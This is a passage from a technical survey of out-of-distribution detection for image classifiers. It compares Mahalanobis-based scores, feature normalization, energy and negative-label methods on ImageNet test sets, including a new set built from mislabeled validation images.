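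They also subtracted the class means from the training vectors and used quantile plots to compare the values along three directions with a normal distribution. A quantile plot shows the sorted values against those expected from a normal distribution, so normally distributed data fall on a straight line. SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3-B, departed strongly from the line because they had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The ViT-B/16 stayed close to the line.

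The classes didn't share a covariance either. A class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about 51% on SwinV2-B and 22% on the ViT-B/16. These percentages are the square roots of the squared relative differences averaged over all directions, which were 0.26 and 0.05.

On SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors scored as familiar and images with long ones as unfamiliar, whether or not they showed a known class. Vector length therefore changes the score without indicating whether the class is new. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the vectors of the NINCO images, which show new classes, by a constant and leaving the vectors of known-class images unchanged. Doubling the NINCO vectors lowered the FPR95 to zero. Halving them raised it to about 100%, and it stayed there when they multiplied the vectors by zero, which removes all information about the images.

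A vector of zeros looks familiar because it can be closer to a class mean than a typical real image is. The average squared Mahalanobis distance from a training image to its own class mean equals the number of features, here 1,024, because the covariance is computed from the same images. Most of this distance comes from small, ordinary differences in hundreds of directions, and a vector of zeros has none of them.

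This also helps explain why Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails to flag plain black or single-colour images. They contain little that activates the network, so their feature vectors tend to be short.

Short vectors are a less convincing explanation for NINCO, because Müller and Hein found that its images often have longer vectors than known images do. The long vectors of some known images may matter more. If they give a small share of known images very low scores, they lower the threshold for FPR95, as probably happened with ViM on Swin and DeiT.

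Normalization may have mainly improved the scores of a small group of known images that had scored very low. This conjecture fits SwinV2-B's results on NINCO, where normalizing the vectors lowered FPR95 by 27 points but raised AUROC only from 89.4% to 92.9%.

Consistent with this, normalization spread the rejected known images over more classes. The rejected 5% came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after. Müller and Hein take an even spread over all 1,000 classes as the ideal, but rejecting 5% of the validation images at random would reach only about 920. Normalization therefore closed about a third of the gap between 634 and 920.

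### Dividing by length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, uses the same normalisation as kNN. It divides each training vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and does the same to each new image's vector before computing its distance.

Suppose two known classes have means (10, 0) and (0, 2), and the covariance is the identity matrix. A novel image at (1.2, 1.2) is close to the second mean only because both vectors are short. An image of the first class lies at (13, 1).

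| Image | Squared distance to nearest mean | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, (1.2, 1.2) | 2.1 | 0.59 |
| Known, (13, 1) | 10 | 0.006 |

The original distances rank the novel image as more familiar than the known image. After normalization, the class means are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the novel image lies halfway between them at about (0.71, 0.71), and the known image almost coincides with the first mean. This example keeps the identity covariance for easy arithmetic. The real method re-estimates the means and covariance from the normalized training vectors, so its distances would be on a different scale.

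Normalization can also make a novel image harder to detect. An image with features (2, 0) has a squared distance of 8 from the nearest mean before normalization, but afterward it lies exactly on the mean of the first class.

Müller and Hein argue that normalisation works because it makes the features fit the Gaussian model better. With normalisation, the average squared difference in variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 on DeiT3-B, and the quantile plots became straighter.

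However, the size of the mismatch doesn't predict the size of the improvement very well. Of the 11 networks for which Müller and Hein report the mismatch, the ViT-B/16 had by far the smallest and was the only one that normalization didn't help on NINCO. Among the others, a larger mismatch didn't go with a larger gain. EVA02-B and the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B had mismatches of 0.21 and 0.23 and improved by 8 points each, while another ViT-B/16 had a mismatch of 0.14 and improved by 24 points. Networks that start with a high FPR95 have more room to improve, which may obscure the relationship.

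Removing the length of the feature vectors isn't enough by itself. On NINCO with SwinV2-B, kNN had an FPR95 of 57.2%, and a score based on the angle between an image's vector and a typical vector for each class had 45.9%. Both ignore length, as Mahalanobis++ does, but neither rescales the features by their covariance. A more flexible Gaussian mixture fitted to the same normalized vectors had an FPR95 of 56.3%, possibly because it had too many parameters to estimate well.

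### The average over 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested 44 networks on OpenOOD's two near sets and three far sets. The average FPR95s were:

| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Three far sets | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.9% | 72.3% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 58.6% | 69.4% | 45.7% | 53.0% |
| kNN | 61.5% | 77.5% | 35.1% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 54.9% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 71.2% | 29.1% | 42.5% |
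| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% | 62.9% | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 68.4% | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 43.2% | 63.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |

The SSB-hard column is calculated from their averages over the two near sets, so its values may be off by a few tenths of a point.

The overall average of 34.9% depends mostly on far images, which make up three of the five sets. On the near sets alone, Mahalanobis++ averaged 52.9%, so it still accepted more than half of the novel images. However, it improved on plain Mahalanobis distance by 9.6 points on the near sets, compared with 6.1 on the far sets.

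Mahalanobis++ had the lowest five-set average on 30 of the 44 networks. The best result on NINCO was 18.4%, with the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-L. The same network had 34.6% without normalisation.

A ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning contributes more than a point to the average gain of 7.6 points. This training method pulls together the features of images from the same class. The network's five-set average fell from 95.5%, about the same as guessing, to 44.5%.

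Relative Mahalanobis++, the relative score on normalized vectors, was almost as good as Mahalanobis++ on the near sets but 6 points worse on the far sets. The subtraction seems to help mainly on networks without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Across the ten designs tested both with and without this pretraining, relative Mahalanobis++ averaged 50.2% on NINCO without it, compared with 52.8% for Mahalanobis++. With pretraining, relative Mahalanobis++ did worse, at 35.9% compared with 33.8%.

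Normalization also helped when the known classes came from CIFAR-100. Across eight networks and six sets of novel images, the average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. This gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 above, although Müller and Hein describe the CIFAR-100 gains as smaller than those on ImageNet-1K.

The results on synthetic images are less consistent. Müller and Hein counted a network as failing on one of the 17 synthetic sets if its FPR95 on that set was at least 10%. Normalization reduced the failures from 10 to 0 on SwinV2-B and from 14 to 0 on a CLIP transformer. But on two networks without ImageNet-21K pretraining, the number of failures barely changed, going from 16 to 15 on a ConvNeXt-B and from 14 to 15 on a DeiT3-B, so short vectors can't be the main problem on those two.

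Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take the success of normalization as a sign that Mahalanobis distance was sound in principle and that the raw features had been the problem. The averages support this, but which score performed best still varied between test sets on the same network.

### Energy against Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard

Müller and Hein give detailed results for three networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table shows FPR95 on NINCO first and on SSB-hard second:

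| Score | ConvNeXtV2-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.4% / 60.1% | 48.2% / 63.8% | 61.0% / 73.2% |
| Energy | 30.1% / 47.8% | 38.3% / 47.8% | 55.9% / 65.2% |
| GEN | 29.7% / 52.3% | 37.0% / 57.0% | 45.2% / 61.5% |
| NeCo | 27.7% / 45.9% | 32.6% / 48.7% | 51.5% / 64.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.3% / 53.8% | 58.2% / 81.4% | 52.5% / 72.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 22.4% / 46.9% | 31.3% / 62.0% | 38.8% / 62.8% |
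| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 24.7% / 51.6% | 34.4% / 62.5% | 38.3% / 61.6% |

NeCo multiplies the largest logit by the fraction of the feature vector's length that lies in the main directions of the training features.

The ranking of scores can change substantially between near-distribution sets, even with the same network. On SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ beat energy by 7 points on NINCO but lost to it by 14 on SSB-hard. On the other two networks, NeCo and GEN were the best scores on SSB-hard, with Mahalanobis++ only about a point behind.

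Normalization improved Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B, although the normalized score still did worse than energy. It lowered the FPR95 on SSB-hard by 19 points, from 81.4%.

Mislabeled images may partly explain the 14-point gap between Mahalanobis++ and energy. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 42% of the SSB-hard images they could judge. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of these, as it does other known images, and rejected everything else would have an FPR95 of about 40%, close to energy's 47.8%. The whole gap could come from Mahalanobis++ accepting mislabeled images that energy rejected, but only if energy rejected at least a third of all mislabeled images. This is possible, since a known object in the background may not produce a high logit.

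But SSB-hard contains the same mislabeled images whichever network is tested, and energy did better on only some networks. Energy had the lower FPR95 on ten of the 44, Mahalanobis++ did on 32, and the scores were practically tied on the other two. Nine of those ten networks had trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K or of about 12,000 ImageNet classes, and the tenth was the contrastive ResNet-50.

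Mahalanobis++ performed best on all of the other 20 networks without such labels. One of these is the large SigLIP transformer, which was trained on images and captions. Its FPR95 on SSB-hard was about 50% with Mahalanobis++ and 65% with energy.

The overlap between ImageNet-21K's labels and SSB-hard's classes seems to explain this pattern. The final logits might preserve more of what a network learned about those classes in pretraining than the distance to the nearest class mean does.

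The ten designs that Müller and Hein tested both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining allow a closer look. Their average FPR95s were:

| Score | NINCO, without | NINCO, with | SSB-hard, without | SSB-hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9% | 44.7% | 84.9% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.8% | 33.8% | 70.0% | 58.8% |

Mahalanobis++ was 15 points better than energy on SSB-hard without pretraining, but the two were about equal with it. Among the convolutional networks, the change was clearest in ConvNeXt-B, where pretraining reduced energy from 88.6% to 49.2% on SSB-hard and Mahalanobis++ from 67.7% to 54.6%, making energy the better score.

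Overlap fits as the reason if we count only the errors above the floor of about 40% on SSB-hard. It should have helped energy more on SSB-hard than on NINCO, where all but one of the classes come from other sources. With the floor subtracted, pretraining removed about 60% of energy's errors on SSB-hard and 41% on NINCO. For Mahalanobis++, the figures were 37% and 36%. Without this correction, energy gained less on SSB-hard than on NINCO, 27 points compared with 31, and the correction relies on a rough estimate of how many images are mislabeled.

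The overlap also leaves some results unexplained. Mahalanobis++ still won on SSB-hard for 12 of the 23 networks trained on the additional labels. It beat energy by about 2 points on the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-L but lost by nearly 8 on SwinV2-L. The overlap is the same for both, so architecture or training must also matter.

### When normalization makes detection worse

Normalization raised the five-set average for three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation with regularization such as weight decay. Both had been among the best networks for plain Mahalanobis distance.

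| Network | NINCO, plain | NINCO, normalized | Five sets, plain | Five sets, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 24.2% | 28.9% | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The ResNet-50 is an exception in a different way, because its near-distribution average improved from 75.5% to 65.4% but its far-distribution average worsened from 32.2% to 43.0%.

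The vectors of the augreg transformers already had regular lengths, and length didn't correlate with the score. The variance mismatch on the ViT-B/16 was 0.05 before and after normalization. This explains why normalization didn't help, but not why it made the results 4 or 5 points worse on NINCO. One possible reason, which Müller and Hein don't test, is that length contains some information about novelty. If novel images tend to have longer vectors than known ones, as they often found on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance could use that difference in a network whose lengths are otherwise regular, and normalization would remove it.

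Feature lengths varied widely in the other ViT-B/16, which was fine-tuned from the same weights with a different learning rate and augmentation, so the architecture and pretraining alone don't make lengths regular. That model also did much worse with plain Mahalanobis distance.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a smaller benefit from normalization. On twelve transformers and the same five sets, it lowered the average FPR95 only from 37.2% to 36.0%. It again raised FPR95 for two ImageNet-21K vision transformers, by about 3 points each. The twelve don't include SwinV2, which gained more than most in Müller and Hein's tests, but its absence is unlikely to fully explain the smaller benefit, since the gains also differed within the same family of networks.

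They treat normalization as a matter of degree:

$$\phi_\beta(f) = \frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the vector stays the same, and with $\beta = 1$ its length becomes 1. Intermediate values reduce differences in length without removing them. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, lengths of 16 and 4 become 4 and 2. A negative $\beta$ increases the differences.

The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks, and for some it was negative. It also varied between sets of novel images on the same network. Janiak and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each network using only known images, based on how many directions nearby vectors spread out in and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest. This lowered the average by a further 0.7 points, to 35.3%. It helped more on the two vision transformers, where it avoided nearly all of the damage from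 full normalization.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) keeps full normalization but uses the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. A known image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances have a high variance. A novel image's distances tend to be more even. In the two-feature example, the normalized known image has squared distances of 0.006 and 1.85, with a variance of 0.85. The novel image's squared distances are both 0.59, so their variance is zero. MahaVar adds this variance to the Mahalanobis++ score.

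Kim and Yoon report a higher AUROC and lower FPR95 than the other Mahalanobis-based scores with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the known classes. The ImageNet-1K result is an average over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

Their theoretical argument fits small sets of classes better. It assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which requires at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes. ViT-B features have only 768, and they acknowledge that the difference in variance is weaker there.

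Having more classes also weakens the signal directly. If one squared distance is zero and the other $C-1$ all equal $K$, their variance is $K^2(C-1)/C^2$. This is $0.09K^2$ with 10 classes but about $0.001K^2$ with 1,000, so ordinary differences among the other 999 distances could easily outweigh the effect of one close match.

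## Mislabelled ImageNet validation images: twenty-one scores in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues found novel images within ImageNet-1K itself, whereas all the tests above used images from outside it. Of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet-1K validation set, at least 655 show something that isn't one of the 1,000 classes, such as a black-footed cat labeled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". A preprint from September 2026 turns these 655 images into a test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, and compares 21 post-hoc scores on it. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, versus 16.9% on NINCO in the same study.

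### How new classes got into the validation set

ImageNet's creators searched the web for images of each class and paid crowd workers to check them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the workers only had to confirm that an image showed the named object, and nobody suggested other labels. A worker who has never heard of a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, will probably confirm "weasel" for a photo of one.

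In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check ImageNet's 13,450 validation images of wild animals, and 12.3% had the wrong label. Nearly all the images labelled "black-footed ferret" showed something else, mostly domestic ferrets.

A wrong label doesn't make an image novel if the right label is another known class. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the whole validation set, and their annotators could flag an image as "uncertain" or as showing no ImageNet-1K class. They didn't record what the flagged images showed instead. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from these images, 2,123 flagged as uncertain and 474 flagged as showing no known class.

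For each image, their annotators had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also saw the known classes that an image-text model ranked closest, and those that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label. The check had three stages:

1. Two annotators independently judged whether the image was novel, known or ambiguous. "Novel" required a specific name for the object and no known class anywhere in the image.
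2. If they agreed, the verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

This left 655 novel images from 522 classes. Another 962 images contained a known class, and 980 were ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had declared free of known classes, 197 contained one.

Labeling mistakes can't explain much of the difficulty, though some of the 655 images may still be mislabeled, especially since 58% are animals. If a detector accepted 95% of the images that really showed a known class and 17% of the rest (roughly the best rate on NINCO), about six in ten images would have to be mislabeled to produce an FPR95 of 65%.

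Whether an image counts as novel also depends on how the classes are defined. Volkov and colleagues revised some definitions to match what the validation images show. A domestic ferret is novel if the class covers only the endangered species, but known if the class is redefined to include all ferrets.

ImageNet-O also consists of images mistaken for known classes, but a ResNet-50 made the mistakes, and Galil and colleagues call the dataset strongly biased for this reason. People made the mistakes in Fi-ImageNet-1k, so its images were not chosen for fooling any of the tested networks. They are still a selection of hard cases, because each one turned up in a search for a known class and a person then accepted it as that class.

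Like ImageNet-OOD, the new set makes it harder for a score to succeed by detecting a difference in style, because its known and novel images came from the same collection process.

### Newer networks on the older test sets

Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran the 21 scores on existing test sets, using eight networks. The table gives the best FPR95 and the best AUROC for each network and set:

| Network | ImageNet-O | NINCO | SSB-hard |
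|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.2% / 79.5% | 59.4% / 86.5% | 73.1% / 78.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 38.4% / 91.5% | 32.0% / 92.8% | 47.6% / 85.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 32.8% / 93.2% | 26.3% / 94.7% | 46.9% / 86.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.9% / 93.6% | 24.2% / 95.6% | 49.9% / 87.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 22.7% / 94.7% | 17.0% / 96.6% | 41.8% / 88.8% |
| EVA02-L | 18.0% / 95.8% | 16.9% / 96.7% | 33.1% / 92.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 30.6% / 93.4% | 29.3% / 92.5% | 48.5% / 83.7% |
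| DINOv3-7B | 30.6% / 92.6% | 18.1% / 96.0% | 51.4% / 85.5% |

ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The next five networks were also trained on ImageNet-21K labels. The two DINO networks are linear probes on backbones pretrained on huge collections of unlabeled images.

The 2026 result on ImageNet-O isn't directly comparable with the one from 2021, when maximum softmax probability (MSP) did no better than guessing on a ResNet-50. ImageNet-O looks far easier in 2026, but the two tests used different measures and different known images, and the 2026 ResNet-50 was trained with a newer recipe.

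The table is optimistic too, because it shows the best of 21 scores, chosen after seeing the results on each set, while someone building a detector would have to choose one score in advance. The two numbers in a cell can come from different scores. With EVA02-L, ViM was best on SSB-hard, but Mahalanobis++ was best on ImageNet-O and NINCO.

Some ImageNet-O images, however, show known classes, which makes the results look worse than they are. EVA02-L's best FPR95 fell from 18.0% to 12.3% when measured only on the 309 images left from Bitterwolf and colleagues' hand-checked sample.

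The results in the table are also consistent with ImageNet-21K labels giving a network an unfair advantage. DINOv3-7B, which had no such labels, was only 1 point of FPR95 behind EVA02-L on NINCO, where nearly all the classes come from sources other than ImageNet-21K. On ImageNet-O and SSB-hard, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, it was 13 and 18 points behind. ConvNeXtV2-L had a similar but smaller advantage over DINOv3-7B. These networks differ in many other ways, but we would expect this pattern if learning the novel classes by name helps a network reject them.

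### Results on the mislabeled images

On Fi-ImageNet-1k itself, the main scores had these results, with FPR95 first and AUROC second:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% / 71.8% | 78.3% / 75.5% | 70.5% / 74.4% | 80.2% / 75.3% |
| Energy | 88.9% / 71.5% | 74.5% / 78.3% | 67.2% / 68.9% | 70.8% / 79.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% / 61.5% | 69.2% / 81.4% | 66.7% / 83.3% | 93.0% / 70.8% |
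| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% / 70.4% | 69.0% / 80.3% | 65.0% / 83.8% | 74.8% / 76.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 81.1% | 65.0% / 84.2% | 64.4% / 80.6% |
| kNN | 91.5% / 54.1% | 83.5% / 69.5% | 75.3% / 78.3% | 84.0% / 73.7% |
| ViM | 87.0% / 71.4% | 73.9% / 79.5% | 68.2% / 81.9% | 79.8% / 79.4% |

Better networks improved detection much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on the older sets. The best FPR95 fell by only 15 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k between ResNet-50 and EVA02-L, compared with 51 on ImageNet-O and 42 on NINCO. MSP's AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1k was between 71% and 76% for all four networks, even though DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

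Pretraining also helped less than it had on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared seven designs with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The pretrained version did better in every pair, but the best FPR95 fell by only 4.7 points on average. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' comparison on NINCO, pretraining had lowered the average FPR95 of the same seven designs by at least 13 points with every score.

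How energy and Mahalanobis distance compare on EVA02-L depends heavily on the measure. Their FPR95s are almost equal, at 67.2% and 66.7%, but Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC 14 points higher. With either score, two thirds of the novel images pass the usual threshold. Energy ranks many of those images above ordinary known ones, so a stricter threshold would exclude fewer of them than it would with Mahalanobis distance.

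Plain Mahalanobis distance nearly failed on DINOv3-7B, with an FPR95 of 93.0%. Normalizing the features lowered this to 74.8%, subtracting the distance to all training images lowered it to 70.2%, and doing both lowered it to 64.4%. The gain from subtraction fits Ren and colleagues' finding that this relative distance helps most on networks without fine-tuning. But DINOv2-g had no fine-tuning either, and relative distance lowered its FPR95 only from 69.9% to 69.3%.

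The new set isn't clearly the hardest by AUROC. EVA02-L's best AUROC was 84.2% on the new set and 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, another set in the comparison. But many IN1k-OOD images contain known classes, and the AUROC rose to 91.3% on a cleaned sample.

### What 655 images can settle

FPR95 is a percentage of the novel images, so its sampling error follows from the usual formula for a proportion. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the standard error is

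$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{655}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}$$

An FPR95 of 65% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 69%. The threshold adds little error because it comes from 48,365 known images.

Despite this, the new set is clearly harder than NINCO, but the order of the best scores is uncertain. On EVA02-L, 13 of the 21 scores lie within 3.2 points of each other, including energy, ViM and three of the study's four Mahalanobis versions besides the winner. The overall record is also uncertain, because DINOv3-7B's 64.4% beats EVA02-L's 65.0% by about four images.

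Two scores on the same network rank the same 655 images, so the error of the gap between them depends on how often they disagree. If the first score alone accepts $b$ images and the second alone accepts $c$, the standard error of a small gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{655}$$

On DINOv3-7B, relative Mahalanobis++ leads the next best score by 2.8 points, or 18 images. The standard error of this lead depends on how many images the two scores disagree on. If they disagree on 60, it is 1.2 points and the lead is probably real, but if they disagree on 150, it is 1.9 points and the lead could easily be luck. The 10-point gap between kNN and Mahalanobis++ on EVA02-L is too large to attribute to chance.

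Picking the lowest of many results also favors those that are low partly by chance. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the 21 scores on 30 classifiers, or 630 combinations, so the best one would probably do slightly worse on a fresh set of similar images.

To check the formula, they drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the older sets. The average FPR95 stayed within 0.13 points of the full set's value, and the spread matched the formula. This shows that a small set isn't biased towards a high FPR95, but the check treats every image as independent. That assumption is fairly reasonable for Fi-ImageNet-1k, which has 522 classes, but less so for NINCO, which has only 64. A result on NINCO therefore depends more on which classes were included than the number of images suggests.

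### Giving the detector other names to choose from

Image-text models such as CLIP can compare a photograph with names outside the known classes, as Fort and colleagues did with the ten true names from CIFAR-10. In *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead use a long list of dictionary words, called negative labels, chosen to be unlike the known names. They argue that almost any novel image will match something on a long enough list.

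Let $\cos(x,t)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and text $t$, with $t_c$ for the known names and $n_m$ for the negative labels. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(x,t_c)/\tau} + \sum_m e^{\cos(x,n_m)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.01$$

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the only known name is "triceratops" and the only negative label is "T-Rex". A photograph of a T-Rex with similarities of 0.28 to "triceratops" and 0.30 to "T-Rex" scores $1/(1+e^2) = 0.12$. A photograph of a triceratops with similarities of 0.31 and 0.28 scores $1/(1+e^{-3}) = 0.95$. If the negative label were "carburetor" instead, with a similarity of 0.15 to both photographs, both would score almost 1. A negative label therefore helps only if it fits the novel image about as well as the known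 names do.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists on eight image-text models that had no training on the ImageNet-1K labels. One list had 5,000 words from WordNet, selected for being far from the known names. For another, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 similar but distinct categories for each known class, which gave about 19,600 "sibling" names. They also tried the true names of the novel classes. The average FPR95s were:

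| Negative labels | Fi-ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-O | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest softmax probability) | 79.7% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| WordNet | 74.6% | 57.6% | 44.9% | 62.3% |
| Generated siblings | 58.6% | 53.4% | 50.4% | 61.8% |
| WordNet and siblings | 58.8% | 47.6% | 40.7% | 57.6% |
| True names | 13.8% | 19.0% | 5.3% | 22.9% |

Using the siblings cut the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by 21 points. The best single model, SigLIP2-g, reached 51.3% this way, 13 points lower than any classifier with any of the 21 scores. On NINCO, the classifiers still did much better, averaging 27.9% with their best scores.

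The WordNet list did poorly on the new set because its words are far from every known class, so it is unlikely to include "tayra". On NINCO it did better than the sibling list. The right list therefore depends on what images of new classes the system will receive, which an operator may not know.

The sibling names may also have had an advantage on this set, because GPT-5.4 wrote both the names and the descriptions that the annotators saw when they named the novel classes. If GPT-5.4 tends to use the same names in both tasks, the sibling list would match this test's labels better than it would match labels from another source.

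### Are the features good enough?

With the true names, five of the eight models had an FPR95 below 10%. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the features of current image-text models are sufficient and that only the vocabulary is missing. This has some merit, because no list of names could separate a tayra from a weasel if their features were the same. But the conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows in a few ways.

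First, the list of true names differs from the sibling list in size as well as coverage. It has 522 names instead of about 19,600, so a known image has far fewer wrong names to match by accident. *NegRefine* (2025) attributes such matches to CLIP's tendency to prefer specific names to general ones. A negative label that is a subcategory of a known class can therefore match images of that class and cause the detector to reject them.

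The length of the sibling list seems to matter. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged the names from ten runs of GPT-5.4, the list grew to about 74 names per class. The longer list must have covered at least as many of the novel classes, but the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%. If missing names were the only problem, it should have fallen. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from missing names and how much from extra ones.

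Second, the true names fit the test images unusually well. Most of the 522 names apply to only one image each, and some read like captions, such as "cloud-filled sky" for a picture originally labeled "wool". A model can match a caption to its picture without being able to recognize other members of the class.

The SSB-hard result suggests that this test measures, in large part, how well models match images to names. With the true names, the models accepted only 22.9% of the SSB-hard images on average, yet Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a known class in 42% of those they could judge. The models must have rejected many images that do show a known class, presumably because those images also matched their "novel" name. Matching an image to that name is good labeling, but it doesn't require noticing that no known class fits.

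Third, the result applies to some image-text models and not to features in general. CLIP-B/16 still accepted 33.6% of the novel images even with the true names. The test didn't include ResNet-50 or EVA02-L, and classifiers like these have no text to compare an image with.

The better image-text models seem to have the information needed to tell most of these images apart from the known classes. It is much less clear whether any list written without knowing the answers could get close to 13.8%.

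### Could errors in the training labels be responsible?

The ImageNet-1K training images were collected in much the same way as the validation images, so they probably contain similar mistakes. If some of the training images labeled "weasel" show tayras, the network has learned to call tayras weasels. A high score for a tayra would then correctly reflect the network's training, and no post-hoc score could be expected to fix the problem.

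Some ImageNet training images belong to none of its classes. Kisel and colleagues found wild cats from Central and South America among the training images for "tiger cat", which is supposed to mean a striped domestic cat. The training images for "canoe" include many kayaks. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) calls this kind of error open-set noise, because the right label isn't one of the known classes. In closed-set noise, the right label is another known class, as when a tiger is labeled "tiger cat".

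Volkov and colleagues relabeled only the validation images, so we don't know how common open-set noise is in the training set. The training set is about 26 times as large, so at the same rate, a class with one image in the validation set would have about 26 in the training set. The real number is probably lower for most of the 522 classes, because many of them will have appeared in the validation set by chance.

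Results from the image-text models are some evidence against this explanation. These models never trained on ImageNet-1K labels, but without negative labels their average FPR95 was still 19 points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. Much of the difficulty must therefore have another source, most likely how closely the images resemble known classes. However, these models learned from web captions, and some of the original mistakes may have started there. If a photographer posts a tayra as a weasel, for example, the error can affect both kinds of model.

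The gap between the two sets was 42 points for the eight classifiers and 19 points for the image-text models. Errors in the ImageNet-1K labels could account for part of this difference, but the image-text models also did much worse on NINCO, which left less room for a gap.

None of the closest experiments tests the idea directly. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on clean and wrong labels and applied 20 post-hoc scores. The median AUROC fell by more than 5 points when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. Wrong labels also made pretrained ResNet-50s worse at detecting unfamiliar bird species and aircraft models. But the mislabelled images all belonged to known classes (closed-set noise), so the networks never saw a novel class under a known label, and the damage came from learning the known classes badly.

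Training methods designed to cope with wrong labels may not solve the problem either. According to *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), they improve classification but do little for OOD detection.

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, improved OOD detection by adding images of novel classes to the training data, with random labels that kept changing during training. A network can't learn that kayaks are canoes if the label is "canoe" in one round and "teapot" in the next, so it learns to be unsure about them. In ImageNet-1K, the kayaks are always labeled "canoe", so a network can learn that they are canoes.

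A direct test would search the training images of each original label for the novel class that annotators found in the validation set, remove any images of that class, and retrain the network. The FPR95 on the matching Fi-ImageNet-1k images should then fall, and by more than it does after removing the same number of random images. A test with kNN wouldn't need any retraining. If a tayra scores as familiar only because its nearest neighbors are other tayras labeled "weasel", deleting those from the stored training images should make it score as less familiar.
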